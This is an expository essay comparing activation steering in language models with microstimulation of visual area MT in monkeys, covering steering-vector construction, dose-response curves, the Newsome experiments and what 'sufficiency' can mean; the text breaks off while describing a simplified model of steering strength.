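# Activation addition compared with microstimulation, and what inducing a behaviour can show

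## The two methods and what "sufficient" means

Activation addition, or steering, is a way of changing what a large language model writes without retraining it. A researcher adds a fixed vector to the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text, and the output shifts, for example towards refusing requests or answering in German. Microstimulation is a much older technique from neuroscience. A researcher passes small pulses of current through a fine electrode in an animal's brain to make nearby neurons fire, and observes what the animal does.

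Both techniques give control over behaviour, and researchers also treat the results as evidence. If intervening on part of a system produces a behaviour, they may infer that this part also has a role in the behaviour without the intervention. Neuroscientists made such inferences long before language models existed, especially from experiments in which stimulating a monkey's visual cortex changed its judgement of moving dots. Researchers who steer language models now reason similarly.

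### What an electrode does

Neurons signal to one another with spikes, brief electrical pulses, and a neuron's firing rate is the number of spikes it produces per second. To find out what a neuron responds to, an experimenter varies one feature of a stimulus and records the firing rate at each value. The resulting curve is the neuron's tuning. Many neurons in area MT, or V5, a region of visual cortex that gets much of its input from earlier visual areas, are tuned for motion. *A Rich Source of Labels for Deep Network Models* (2016) lists the features that affect their firing rates, including the direction and speed of the motion and binocular disparity, the small difference between the images in the two eyes. A neuron that fires fastest for rightward motion has rightward as its preferred direction, and its firing rate drops as the motion turns away from that direction.

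MT neurons that lie close together tend to share a preferred direction. The method depends on this, because the current excites whatever cells are near the electrode tip, regardless of what they respond to. If those cells had a random mix of preferences, the extra spikes would favour no direction. Because nearby cells tend to have the same preference, an experimenter can record at a site to find which direction the cells there prefer, then stimulate the same site while the monkey watches real dots and reports which way they are moving. In the MT experiments, stimulation shifted the reports towards the direction that the stimulated cells preferred.

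Researchers stimulate MT cells because recording alone can't show whether the monkey's report depends on them. Rightward motion of the dots makes certain MT cells fire and also leads the monkey to report rightward motion, so firing and report would go together even if the report depended on some other part of the brain. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) makes the general point that no amount of observation can exclude an unobserved common cause, whereas changing the neural response while leaving the stimulus and task unchanged gives strong evidence of a causal role. It therefore counts the MT result as evidence that the area functions as a representation of motion direction. It treats another area, LIP, differently because stimulation there altered how quickly monkeys reported a direction, which suggests a role in representing the strength of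 the evidence.

### What a steering vector is added to

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position a transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, keeps a vector of several thousand numbers and updates it layer by layer. Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, gives the update in a simplified form. If h is the vector at one position when a layer begins, the layer does two things in turn:

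h̃ = h + attention(h and the vectors at earlier positions)

h_next = h̃ + MLP(h̃)

The attention step brings in information from other positions. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, transforms the vector at a single position. Each step adds its output to what is already there, so the vector is a running sum, which interpretability researchers call the residual stream. In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner compare it to an addressable memory, in which different components write to and read from different parts of the space.

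Steering replaces h at a chosen layer with a shifted copy:

h ← h + αv

Here v is the steering vector, and the coefficient α sets how much of it to add. A negative α moves h in the opposite direction. The method relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which is the assumption that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. If a concept has direction v, moving h along v should strengthen that concept.

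Because the residual stream is a running sum, adding αv can change the output in two ways. The added term stays in the sum through to the output unless a later component cancels it, so it can directly raise or lower the probabilities of particular tokens. Every later layer also takes the shifted vector as input and may compute something different from it. An experimenter cannot tell from the output text alone how much of the change came from each route.

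The Eiffel Tower model that Louapre (2025) documents in *The Eiffel Tower Llama* makes a good concrete case. In a video tutorial on the same model, *Neurostimulation‑Style Steering of LLMs*, the presenter takes Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 32 layers, and adds a vector for the Eiffel Tower after layer 15. Asked for business ideas, the unmodified model suggests e-commerce and services. With a coefficient of 4 the suggestions turn to food and bakeries. With 8 they turn to wine and travel, and when asked who it is, the model replies that it is a large metal structure. (Coefficients much higher than that produce gibberish.)

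Those coefficients are meaningful only in that one set-up. The method adds αv to h, and the size of the addition is the length of αv, so doubling v has the same effect as doubling α. The length of h matters too, since the same addition changes a short vector proportionally more than a long one. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, measured the length of their unscaled steering vectors as a fraction of the length of the residual stream across models of the Qwen3 family. The fraction varied between 0.12 and 0.27, with no clear relation to model size, so the same coefficient could be more than twice as strong an intervention in one model as in another. To correct for this, they scale v to length 1 and set α to a fixed fraction of the length of h.

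### Where the vector comes from

The early method used a single pair of prompts. To make GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, write angrier text, Turner and colleagues (*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, 2023) took its activations for "Anger", subtracted those for "Calm", and added the difference to its activations during a new run.

Turner's group tested whether the steering vector only inserts the word "Anger" into the prompt. They added the word's embedding, the vector that stands for a token before any layer has processed it, at layer 20. This had far less effect than the usual steering vector. A vector taken from just before layer 2 and added at layer 20 did much better, though still not as well as the usual one. Most of the steering vector's effect therefore comes from processing in the model's layers, which suggests that it does more than insert the word, at least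 for this vector in this rather old model.

Two prompts differ in many ways besides the intended one. Contrastive activation addition, which Rimsky and colleagues introduced later in 2023, deals with this by averaging over many pairs. As Akar describes the recipe, the researcher runs the model on a positive and a negative example from each pair, reads the activation at one layer and at the last token, and takes the mean of the differences:

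v = (1/n) Σ [h(positive example i) − h(negative example i)]

This equals the mean over the positive examples minus the mean over the negative ones, so it is commonly called the "difference of means". *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) gives harmful and harmless prompts as an example of such sets. As n grows, the effect of any one pair's peculiarities on v shrinks, but v keeps any difference that all the pairs share, including unwanted ones. For example, if every harmful prompt were also longer than its harmless partner, v would partly reflect length.

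The choice of source text makes a large difference. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) kept the injection method fixed and varied only the texts and token positions from which they built the vector. They counted an output as a success if it showed the target behaviour and was still readable. Averaged over three models and four families of target, the success rate was 0.476 when they built the vector from the last token of a prompt that asked for the behaviour but had no answer yet, and 0.198 when they averaged over the tokens of an answer that already showed the behaviour. They conclude that the useful signal lies in states where the model is about to produce the behaviour.

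A neuroscientist picks a site in MT because of what its cells respond to, and then hopes that the same cells influence the monkey's report. In the language models of this study, activations recorded from text that plainly contained the behaviour were a poor means of producing it. Selectivity is therefore a reason to try a site or a direction, but whether it affects behaviour remains unknown until someone intervenes on it.

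### The experiments side by side

| | Microstimulation of area MT | Activation addition |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Neurons around the electrode tip | Residual stream at a chosen layer, at one or more token positions |
| Selectivity measured beforehand | Direction of motion to which the local neurons respond most | Difference in activation between two contrasting prompts or sets of texts |
| What the researcher injects | Pulses of current, which cause extra spikes | The vector αv |
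| Strength | Current and rate of the pulses | Length of αv |
| Natural input present | Moving dots, of which a larger or smaller share move together | A prompt |
| Behaviour measured | The monkey's report of the direction of motion | The generated text, or the probability of chosen tokens |

One advantage of steering a model is repeatability. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses a difference-of-means vector at layer 40 and has the model always pick its most probable next token, so any difference between two runs on the same prompt comes from the steering strength α alone. A run with α = 0 controls for drift introduced by the software. A monkey's state of mind changes between trials even when it sees the same dots, so a neuroscientist has to compare many stimulated trials with many unstimulated ones.

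The size of the intervention is also easier to interpret in a model. Researchers compute v from the model's own activations, so they can compare the length of αv directly with the changes that ordinary text produces at the same place. A microstimulation current, measured in microamperes, has no such natural counterpart.

In another respect the electrode has the advantage, because it excites real cells whose tuning the experimenter has just measured. A steering vector is spread over thousands of coordinates, and nothing in its construction guarantees that the model ever uses it as a unit.

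Several authors have briefly drawn the parallel in print. *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks* (2019) tried an analogue of microstimulation in a network that recognises handwritten digits. It shifted the biases, the constants that a network adds inside each layer, and found that the network could then classify noise as a digit. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) place optogenetics, which controls neurons with light, in the same table row as activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run of a model with the activation from another. Millière and Buckner briefly mention brain stimulation in a list of interventions, but note major disanalogies between brains and networks. Wu and colleagues write of an "AI neuroscience" that records and perturbs representations. The presenter of the video tutorial draws the parallel most explicitly,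 calling steering "loosely analogous" to neurostimulation and likening the electrode to a hook, the piece of code that adds the vector while the model runs.

Two other works combine the techniques. *Brain-language fusion enables interactive neural readout and in-silico experimentation* (2025) feeds human brain scans into a language model that describes what the person was looking at. Raising the recorded activity at the 1% most face-selective points made words for people more likely, even for scenes with nobody in them, and the effect grew with the size of the increase. *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025) uses artificial networks to choose where to stimulate a monkey's visual cortex.

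### Sufficient, given what?

Neuroscientists have standard terms for what such experiments show. Klink, Aubry and colleagues (2021), in *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates*, write that manipulating a piece of neural tissue and observing the consequences can demonstrate its "necessity and sufficiency" for a behaviour. Evidence for necessity usually comes from removing or silencing the tissue, and evidence for sufficiency from activating it. Interpretability researchers have adopted both terms. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), puts them among its basic notions of causal inference.

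Some biologists, including Gomez-Marin (2017) and Yoshihara and Yoshihara (2018), object that their colleagues use "necessary and sufficient" loosely. In logic, "A is necessary and sufficient for B" means that B occurs if and only if A does. No brain area is related to a behaviour in this way. If activity in MT were strictly sufficient for a report of rightward motion, an animal would make that report whenever the activity occurred, even if it was asleep or had never learned the task.

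Another mistake, which is harder to notice, is to use one name for two different events, as in "MT activity is necessary and sufficient." A lesion removes the area's ordinary activity, while an electrode adds a burst of spikes, timed by a machine, in whichever cells lie near its tip. The same mistake can happen with a model, when a researcher deletes the component of h that lies along v in one experiment and adds a large multiple of v in another.

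It is better to make the background explicit. On the interventionist account of causation that Millière and Buckner adopt, X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probability of Y, with all other variables held fixed. A sufficiency claim in this modest sense says that an intervention produces a behaviour given the rest of the system and the input. For steering, with B for the behaviour and x for the prompt:

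P(B | x, with the push) is well above P(B | x, without the push)

The claim holds for that model and for prompts like x. The effect depends heavily on what the model has already learned. The Eiffel Tower vector can turn a list of business ideas towards bakeries because the model learned to associate them with Paris from its training text, and the tutorial cautions that steering teaches a model no new knowledge.

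Necessity also depends on the background. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* (Slonina, Poole and Bizley, 2022), a review of work on auditory cortex, describes an experiment on locating sounds in which researchers silenced the primary area and its neighbour, the dorsal zone. Silencing both produced the deficit that earlier work had attributed to the primary area, but silencing either one alone did not produce a comparable deficit. So neither area is strictly necessary while the other still works, but it would be odd to conclude that neither contributes.

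We therefore need a third notion, normal use. A signal is in normal use if the system's own computation depends on it for ordinary inputs, with nobody intervening. Slonina and colleagues similarly separate functions in which an area is "normally involved" from those for which it is "strictly necessary". They also distinguish an instructive role from a permissive one. Roughly, an area with an instructive role supplies information that guides the behaviour, while one with a permissive role only keeps other circuits working. If there is a backup, a signal can be in normal use without being necessary. An intervention can also be sufficient without any normal use, if it activates a route through the system that ordinary inputs leave inactive.

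### Five claims that a successful push might support

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, separate three properties that steering research often treats as one: whether the steering works, whether its effect is specific to the direction, and whether later computation uses the edited activation as a state. They also ask whether a vector still works when scaled down to the size of a natural change. Adding the question of normal use gives five claims, in rough order of ambition.

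1. The push changes behaviour. On the same inputs, the target behaviour is more frequent with αv than without it. This is the plain sufficiency claim, and an unsteered control run is enough to test it.

2. The effect is specific to the direction. Vectors of the same length that point elsewhere do not produce it. Specific does not mean unique, however. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one can alter a steering vector by adding components at right angles to it and see no difference in behaviour.

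3. The effect occurs at natural strength. The push is no larger than the changes that ordinary inputs produce at the same site. For MT the corresponding question is whether the current does about as much as a believable change in the dots would.

4. The push acts through the usual computation. Later layers treat the altered activation as they would treat the same value if the input had produced it. Suppose a model keeps a running count, and a researcher changes an internal 3 to a 5. If the next instruction is to add one, the model should then answer 6, and if it is to subtract one, 4. A push that merely favours the token "6" would fail on the second instruction. Evidence of this kind is scarce, and *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) starts from the complaint that researchers lack a mechanistic understanding of how steering vectors interact with a model's components.

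5. The model normally uses the direction. Its behaviour on ordinary inputs depends on how far h lies along v. A push cannot establish this alone, because the claim concerns runs in which nobody pushes. The evidence has to come from the values that arise naturally, for instance by removing them or exchanging them between runs and checking whether the behaviour changes as it should.

Each claim needs its own experiment, because a later claim in the order can be true when an earlier one is false. A small push could alter behaviour in the same way that any other small push would, which would make the third claim true and the second false. A model could also rely on a direction in its ordinary work, yet a push along that direction might not change its behaviour because other signals outweigh the push.

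## What stimulating area MT showed, and why it was believed

More than 90% of the neurons in area MT are selective for the direction of motion, so MT was an obvious place to look for the signals behind a monkey's judgements of motion. But a brain can contain information that it does not use. *Playing the electric light orchestra* (Cicmil and Krug, 2015), a review of stimulation experiments on visual cortex, gives the example of neurons that respond consistently to a depth signal that produces no coherent impression of depth.

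Beginning in the late 1980s, a group around William Newsome at Stanford found that damage to MT impairs judgements of motion, that MT neurons are sensitive enough to account for how well monkeys judge motion, and that extra spikes in MT change what monkeys report.

### The task and the neurons

*Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) describes the display the group used throughout. A monkey keeps its eyes on a point in the middle of a screen while a circular patch of dots appears off to one side. Each dot lasts only briefly before a new one replaces it. Some new dots appear a fixed step away from the old ones, always in the same direction, and these carry the motion signal. The rest appear at random places. The motion strength is the percentage of dots in the signal, so a patch at 0% has no overall direction and a patch at 100% moves entirely one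 way. After a second or two the patch disappears and two lights come on, one for each of two opposite directions. The monkey reports a direction by looking at one of the lights, and it gets a drink if it is correct.

The group first recorded from 60 MT neurons while monkeys did this task. They wanted to know how accurately an observer could judge the direction of motion from one neuron's spike counts alone. They paired each neuron with an imaginary "antineuron", identical except that it prefers the opposite direction, and assumed the observer would choose the preferred direction of whichever cell fired more. The observer's chance of being right is then the chance that a spike count drawn at random from trials with motion in the neuron's preferred direction exceeds one drawn at random from trials with motion in the opposite direction.

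For one typical neuron, the observer reached 82% correct at a motion strength of 4.4%. The monkey needed a slightly higher strength, 6.1%, to do as well on the same trials. For 76% of the neurons, the monkey's threshold was within a factor of two of the neuron's. MT therefore carries enough information to support the judgements, and damaging it made them worse, but these recordings could not establish that the monkey's decision used the direction signals in particular.

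### The stimulation experiment

The experimenters lowered an electrode into MT and recorded from the cells near its tip. They noted which direction and speed of motion the cells preferred and located their receptive field, the part of the visual field where a stimulus affects their firing. They accepted a site only if the preferred direction stayed the same over at least 150 micrometres of electrode travel. Judging by earlier measurements, the current they planned to use would directly excite cells within about 85 micrometres of the tip.

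Next they matched the task to the site. They placed the patch of dots over its receptive field, set the dots to its preferred speed, and made its preferred direction and the opposite direction the two possible answers. On a random half of the trials, they stimulated the site with pulses of 10 microamperes, 200 per second, for exactly as long as the dots were on the screen.

The monkeys still got a drink only for reporting the direction in which the dots had really moved, so following the current would lose them drinks whenever the current and the dots indicated different directions. If they could sense the current at all, their best policy was to ignore it. Stimulated and unstimulated trials came in random order, so the monkeys could not prepare for one or the other.

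Newsome and colleagues report results from 62 sites in three monkeys. Stimulation significantly changed the monkeys' choices at 30 sites: 18 of 38 in one monkey, 9 of 16 in another and 3 of 8 in the third. At 29 of those 30, the monkey chose the cells' preferred direction more often with the current than without it.

Chance is a poor explanation for these results. If the current did nothing, about three of the 62 sites would pass a 5% significance threshold. If the current had an effect but in a random direction, at least 29 of the 30 sites with an effect would agree with the tuning only about three times in 100 million. A greater difficulty is that half of the sites had no detectable effect, although the experimenters had chosen all of them for their clear tuning.

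The direction of the dots' motion also had to be hard to judge. When nearly all the dots move left, a monkey answers "left" almost every time, and a modest push towards "right" would rarely change its answer. Salzman, Murasugi and colleagues (1992), in *Microstimulation in visual area MT*, likewise used motion near the monkeys' threshold.

### Measuring the current in dots

A count of extra choices is hard to interpret because it depends on how difficult the trials were, so the group instead expressed the effect of the current as an amount of visual motion.

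Let c be the motion strength, positive when the dots move in the cells' preferred direction and negative when they move the opposite way. Let P be the probability that the monkey reports the preferred direction. The psychometric function, which plots P against c, is an S-shaped curve, and a logistic function fits it well:

logit P = log[P / (1 − P)] = bc

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, and b measures how much each percentage point of motion changes it. Now suppose that the current adds a constant k to the logit on stimulated trials:

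logit P = bc + k = b(c + s), where s = k/b

Written this way, the current has the same effect on choices as raising the motion strength by s, and the whole curve moves to the left by s percentage points. This s is the equivalent evidence. (Many monkeys also lean slightly towards one of the answers. That adds a further constant to both equations but leaves s unchanged.)

As an illustration with made-up numbers, take b = 0.1 per percentage point and s = 10:

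| Motion strength c | P without current | P with current | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 12% | 27% | +15 |
| −10 | 27% | 50% | +23 |
| 0 | 50% | 73% | +23 |
| +10 | 73% | 88% | +15 |
| +20 | 88% | 95% | +7 |

The added evidence is the same in every row, but the change in choices varies threefold. An experimenter who tested only the last row would think the effect was small. The second row also shows how to measure s directly, because s is the strength of opposing motion that exactly cancels the effect of the current.

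Newsome and colleagues show two sites in detail. At one, where they call the effect moderate, the shift was 7.7 percentage points of motion strength, and the monkey made 43 more choices of the preferred direction over the whole experiment. At the other, the shift was 20.1 points, and the monkey made 118 more such choices. Even the smaller shift is large, because in the recording experiment described above, a monkey was right 82% of the time at a motion strength of only 6.1%. So a tiny current in a patch of cortex roughly the size of a single column, the unit within which MT cells share a preferred direction, could affect choices as much as motion that a monkey usually judges correctly. The experimenters write that this surprised them.

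Equivalent evidence shows whether the push has a natural strength. At these sites it did, because dots could easily have produced a change of that size. But equivalent evidence describes only the effect on choices, and two interventions can shift a curve by the same amount while producing quite different patterns of spikes.

### Why the result was convincing

Almost any current in the brain might change behaviour somehow, for example by distracting the animal or moving its eyes. The MT result persuaded people because the data do not match what such explanations predict.

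The experimenters measured the tuning at each site before stimulating it, so they could predict which answer would become more frequent. Distraction would not produce this effect, because a distracted monkey makes more mistakes in both directions, which would flatten the psychometric function, and has no reason to favour rightward motion at one site and upward motion at another.

The monkey answered with its eyes, so an effect on the eye muscles is a more plausible explanation. But the current would then have to evoke, at each site, the eye movement that matched the tuning of the cells at the electrode tip. The preferred directions, the receptive fields and the eye movements that counted as a "preferred" answer all varied widely from site to site.

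The effect also depended on location. In one electrode track, the neurons' preferred direction flipped abruptly. The experimenters stimulated on both sides of the flip, 250 micrometres apart, and biased the monkey's choices in opposite directions. In another test, they moved the dots away from the receptive field of the stimulated cells, and the effect shrank greatly or vanished. This second result is also evidence against the idea that the current simply created a preference for one answer, because such a preference should not depend on where the dots are.

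This precision had limits. The experimenters had explored the tissue only along the electrode's path, so they did not know what cells 50 micrometres to the side preferred. In some experiments the current almost certainly reached neighbouring columns, and the stimulated cells may have activated others.

#### Adding evidence or overriding the decision

It is harder to tell whether the current contributed to the monkey's decision or sometimes replaced it. Suppose the current forced a report of the preferred direction on 46% of stimulated trials and did nothing on the rest. The monkey would then choose the preferred direction on 73% of trials at a motion strength of 0, exactly as in the table. With strong opposing motion, say −60%, it would still do so on about 46% of trials, whereas a shift of 10 points predicts fewer than 1%. Measured curves generally look like shifts, but experiments mostly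 used weak motion, where the two accounts are harder to tell apart.

Response times provide a better test. In a later version of the experiment, two monkeys could answer as soon as they were ready, and the current stayed on until they did. Stimulation biased choices at 15 of 20 sites, and the analysis covered about 10,000 trials at those 15. When the monkeys chose the preferred direction, they were 39 and 37 milliseconds faster with the current than without it. When they chose the opposite direction, they were 44 and 58 milliseconds slower.

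The slowing matters because it shows that the current affected even the decisions that went against it. If the current had determined the choice on some trials and had no effect on the others, response times would have been normal when the monkey chose the opposite direction. The current had the same effect on errors, speeding up mistaken reports of the preferred direction by about 100 milliseconds and slowing mistaken reports of the opposite direction by 45.

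The experimenters explained both effects as a race between two processes, one accumulating evidence for upward motion and the other for downward motion. Whichever reaches a threshold first determines the answer and the response time. The evidence for "up" is the activity of upward-preferring cells minus that of downward-preferring cells, and the evidence for "down" is the reverse. Stimulating upward-preferring cells therefore speeds up the "up" process and slows the "down" process. The explanation needs the subtraction because, if a "down" decision drew only on downward-preferring cells, stimulating upward-preferring cells would not delay it.

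Response times allow a second estimate of s, because a given amount of motion changes them by a measurable amount. The two estimates agreed well for one monkey (13.7 percentage points from choices and 11.6 from times) and less well for the other (27.7 and 17.4). Across sites, they correlated at 0.97. The effect of the current therefore matched that of the dots well but not perfectly. Another small discrepancy was that the choice curves were about 16% and 28% less steep with the current on. Real motion added to the dots would have moved the curve without flattening it, so the current seems to have added some noise along with the signal.

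#### What did the monkey see?

A monkey that reports rightward motion may see the dots drift right, or it may only be biased towards that answer, and it cannot tell us which. Cicmil and Krug review reports from human patients, who can describe what they experience when stimulated through electrodes placed for medical reasons. One patient had an electrode over a region of cortex that responds to colour. Stimulation there produced a "blue, purple colour", and recordings through the same electrode showed that the site responded most to blue-purple.

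The evidence from other cases is less clear. In one group of patients, stimulating face-selective cortex evoked faces or disrupted the naming of familiar ones at two-thirds of the sites, but at other sites it produced a simple spot of light or nothing. When Cicmil and Krug wrote, nobody had specifically targeted the motion areas of the human brain, although some early work had stimulated sites across the whole cortex. They also note that monkeys seem to need special training to detect a current in the higher visual areas. A current may therefore change what an animal reports about a stimulus without being noticeable by itself.

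### How the rest of the brain reads the map

MT maps the visual field, with columns for every direction of motion in each part of it. Other areas have to turn the activity across all these columns into a single judgement or movement. Once experimenters knew that stimulation could insert a signal into the map, they could use it to find out how those areas do this.

The two-choice task is a coarse test of how the brain combines the two signals, since the monkey can only report the preferred direction or its opposite. Eye movements that track a moving target are more informative because they can take any direction and speed. Suppose a target moves right at 10 degrees per second while a current excites cells that prefer upward motion at the same speed. If the brain follows only the stronger signal, the eyes should move either right or up at 10 degrees per second. If it averages the two velocities,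 they should move diagonally at about 7. If it sums them, they should move along the same diagonal at about 14.

In *How is a sensory map read out?*, Groh, Born and Newsome (1997) stimulated MT in 122 experiments. They studied smooth pursuit, in which the eyes follow a moving target, and saccades, the quick jumps that bring the eyes onto the target and have to allow for its motion.

| Effect of stimulation | Smooth pursuit | Saccades |
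|---|---|---|
| Consistent with averaging | 55 | 70 |
| Consistent with summation | 6 | 2 |
| Apparent impairment of motion processing | 47 | 41 |
| No effect | 14 | 9 |

Groh and colleagues conclude that both systems usually compute an average. Where the results fitted one of the two rules, averaging clearly did better. But "usually" is too strong for pursuit, where fewer than half of the experiments fitted averaging. Almost as many looked like plain impairment, and in those the current behaved more like interference than an extra motion signal.

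They also found that stimulation could make a monkey begin to pursue a stationary target. This is a stronger result than biasing a choice between two lights, because the monkey's eyes moved as though the target were moving.

Averaging here does not contradict the additive rule in the dot task, because the effect of an injected signal depends on the computation that receives it. A monkey deciding between "up" and "down" needs the balance of evidence, and more activity on one side shifts that balance. Tracking a target requires an estimate of velocity, and if signals were summed, two that both indicated 10 degrees per second in the same direction would make the monkey's eyes move at 20.

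#### Why half of the sites had no effect

Most MT neurons are tuned for binocular disparity, and therefore depth, as well as for direction. The dot task does not involve depth, so the early experiments did not account for this tuning. In *Perceptual “Read-Out” of Conjoined Direction and Disparity Maps in Extrastriate Area MT*, DeAngelis and Newsome (2004) measured disparity tuning at 102 sites in three monkeys before stimulating, and presented the dots at a depth to which the cells responded strongly.

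In two of the monkeys, the more sharply a site was tuned for depth, the less stimulation affected the judgement of direction. The correlations were −0.69 and −0.52, so depth tuning accounted for 48% and 27% of the variation in the effect. Stimulating one weakly depth-tuned site shifted the judgement by 38.7 points of motion strength. Stimulating a strongly depth-tuned site in the same monkey caused no significant shift, although the cells there were just as clearly selective for direction.

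DeAngelis and Newsome found no relation between depth tuning and direction tuning in 571 separate recordings, which suggests that depth-tuned sites do not carry poorer information about direction. The current evidently also excited those sites enough to influence behaviour, because when one of these monkeys learned a task in which it judged depth, the strongly depth-tuned sites were the effective ones.

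The third monkey had no such pattern (r = −0.025). Stimulation often biased its judgements at depth-tuned sites too. This monkey was also better at the task, with a threshold of 16.1% against 21.5% and 22.8% for the other two. DeAngelis and Newsome favour the explanation that the monkeys used different strategies. Sites without depth tuning respond well at any depth, so an animal that relies on them can use the same cells on every trial. The third monkey may have learned to use whichever cells responded best. DeAngelis and Newsome could not rule out that the animals' brains were wired differently, though the difference between the monkeys makes that less likely.

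They also varied the depth of the dots at a single site, keeping the electrode position and current the same. Stimulation shifted the curve by 17 points when the dots were at the cells' preferred depth, but had no effect when they were at another depth. The shift returned in full when the dots were moved back to the preferred depth. Across the 65 sites that allowed this comparison, this dependence on depth was significant but fairly weak (r = 0.37).

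These results change how one should interpret a failed stimulation. A site can be sharply tuned for direction and still have little influence on an animal's judgement of direction, because the animal has learned to rely on other cells.

### Other judgements and other areas

If stimulation adds to the evidence at a site, then changing what the monkey judges should change the bias accordingly. *Causal contribution of optic flow signal in Macaque extrastriate visual cortex* (2022) tested this at single sites in area MSTd, which analyses the large patterns of motion that an animal sees as it moves. One site preferred both clockwise rotation of the scene and rightward motion. Stimulating it biased the monkey towards "clockwise" when the scene rotated and towards "rightward" when the scene slid.

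Another group used a cylinder made of moving dots, with its front surface drifting one way and its back surface the other. Without a depth signal, the viewer cannot tell which surface is in front, or therefore which way the cylinder turns. In *A Causal Role for V5/MT Neurons Coding Motion-Disparity Conjunctions* (2013), stimulating MT cells that prefer a combination of direction and depth shifted the reported rotation. Pooled over the significant sites in one monkey, the shift was about two-thirds of the monkey's threshold. Two sites had significant shifts opposite to the direction their tuning predicted, so tuning predicts the outcome well but not perfectly.

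In the same task, equivalent evidence depended on the size of the reward as well as on the current. *Reward modulates the effect of visual cortical microstimulation on perceptual decisions* (2015) compared small and large rewards. At an example site, stimulation was equivalent to 0.027 degrees of disparity when the reward was small and 0.019 degrees when it was large, a reduction of about 30%. The visual stimulus and the electrode were the same in both cases, so a value of s describes a current in a particular animal under particular conditions.

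Inferior temporal cortex, where neurons respond to objects and materials, is a more demanding test because it has no simple physical scale like the direction of motion. Afraz, Kiani and Esteky (2006) built a scale by varying the amount of visual signal in a picture, counting it as positive for faces and negative for other things. They plotted the share of "face" answers against it, as the MT experimenters had plotted choices against motion strength. Stimulating face-selective sites shifted the answers towards "face". The researchers also stimulated either before the cells' earliest normal response to a picture, during that response or later, and compared each with no stimulation. An effect that depends on timing is harder to explain as a general preference for one answer.

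Microstimulation affects judgements of gloss similarly. *Relationship Between the Activities of Gloss-Selective Neurons* (2021) reports 53 sessions in two monkeys, at sites with and without gloss-selective activity. Nearly all the significant effects were sideways shifts of the psychometric function, and only one of these came with a significant change in slope. The currents, at 35 microamperes, were larger than in the original MT work.

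In all of these experiments, researchers had to find a site whose tuning they understood. *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* tries to use artificial networks for that step. The networks have units arranged on a simulated sheet of cortex, trained so that neighbouring units tend to respond alike. The experimenters recorded a monkey's responses to 4,000 images through a grid of electrodes in inferior temporal cortex, and looked for the position on the simulated sheet where a matching grid responded most similarly. They then simulated currents at many sites, with many sequences of gradually changing images, and tried the most promising combinations in the animal.

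*Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* reports mixed results. In the first experiment, combinations with a larger predicted effect tended to have a larger effect in the monkeys, with correlations of 0.58 and 0.53, but stimulation did not significantly bias choices overall in the predicted direction. The second experiment had more candidate sites but only one monkey, because the signal from the other's electrodes had deteriorated. Stimulation produced a significant overall bias this time (p = 0.043), but predicted and actual effects were no longer correlated (r = 0.09). The experimenters also had no time to stimulate random sites paired with random images, so they cannot yet say whether the network's choices were better than arbitrary ones.

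## How the effect of a steering vector grows with its strength

In most of the MT experiments, the experimenters fixed the strength of the current and varied the motion of the dots. Researchers who steer language models usually keep the prompts the same instead, vary the coefficient α, and plot how often the behaviour appears. Such a plot is called a dose-response curve, a term from pharmacology. The curve often rises smoothly, but this by itself is weak evidence that the vector controls the behaviour, because almost any vector would produce a smooth curve.

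### Small pushes

Take one prompt and two possible answers, and let L be the log-odds of the first answer over the second. L depends on h, the vector in the residual stream at the place where the researcher steers. The gradient of L, written g, records how fast L changes as each coordinate of h changes. If the push is small, then

L(h + αv) ≈ L(h) + α(v · g)

The dot product v · g is the length of v times the length of g times the cosine of the angle between them. It is zero only if v is exactly at right angles to g. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a randomly chosen vector is nearly at right angles to g, but almost never exactly. In a residual stream with 4,096 coordinates, the cosine is typically about 1/64 in size. Such a vector has a small effect on L, but the effect is still proportional to α, so it reverses when α changes sign.

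The approximation requires only that the output responds smoothly to small changes in h. The vector v doesn't have to represent anything.

Suppose an answer starts with a probability of 10%, a good steering vector adds 1 to its log-odds per unit of α, and a random vector of the same length adds 0.1. If the approximation holds up to α = 4, the good vector raises the probability to 86% at that strength, and the random one raises it to 14%. Both probabilities rise smoothly along the same S-shaped logistic curve. The good vector stands out because it raises the log-odds ten times as fast, which a researcher can only learn by testing other vectors too.

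A sudden change in the text is also weak evidence that a steering vector's direction is special. If a model always writes its most probable token, the log-odds of an answer can rise from −3 to −0.1 without changing the text, and a slightly stronger vector then changes the answer. The jump comes from the rule for choosing tokens, and the log-odds may have risen steadily.

The approximation eventually fails because g changes as h moves. Since g also differs between prompts, the same vector can raise an answer's log-odds on some prompts and lower them on others. If the log-odds of the behaviour depend linearly on how far h lies along the concept's direction, as the linear representation hypothesis implies, they should keep rising in proportion to α over a wide range. A straight line over that range is therefore better evidence for the hypothesis than a straight line near zero, which we would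 expect even if the hypothesis were false.

### A model simple enough to solve

A full transformer is too complicated for anyone to derive its dose-response curve on paper. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives the curve for a much simpler model.

Taimeskhanov and his co-authors divide their model's vocabulary into non-overlapping groups of equal size, each of which stands for a concept. In their example, the three concepts are lowercase, uppercase and Greek letters. All the tokens in a context come from one group, but the next token may come from another. Each token has two possible probabilities, a higher one after contexts from its own group and a lower one after all other contexts. The model stores a separate trainable vector for every context and converts it into token probabilities with one matrix multiplication and a softmax, the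 function that turns scores into probabilities. It has no attention or MLP, so these are the only two steps between adding the steering vector and the output. They also assume perfect training, so that the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in its training data.

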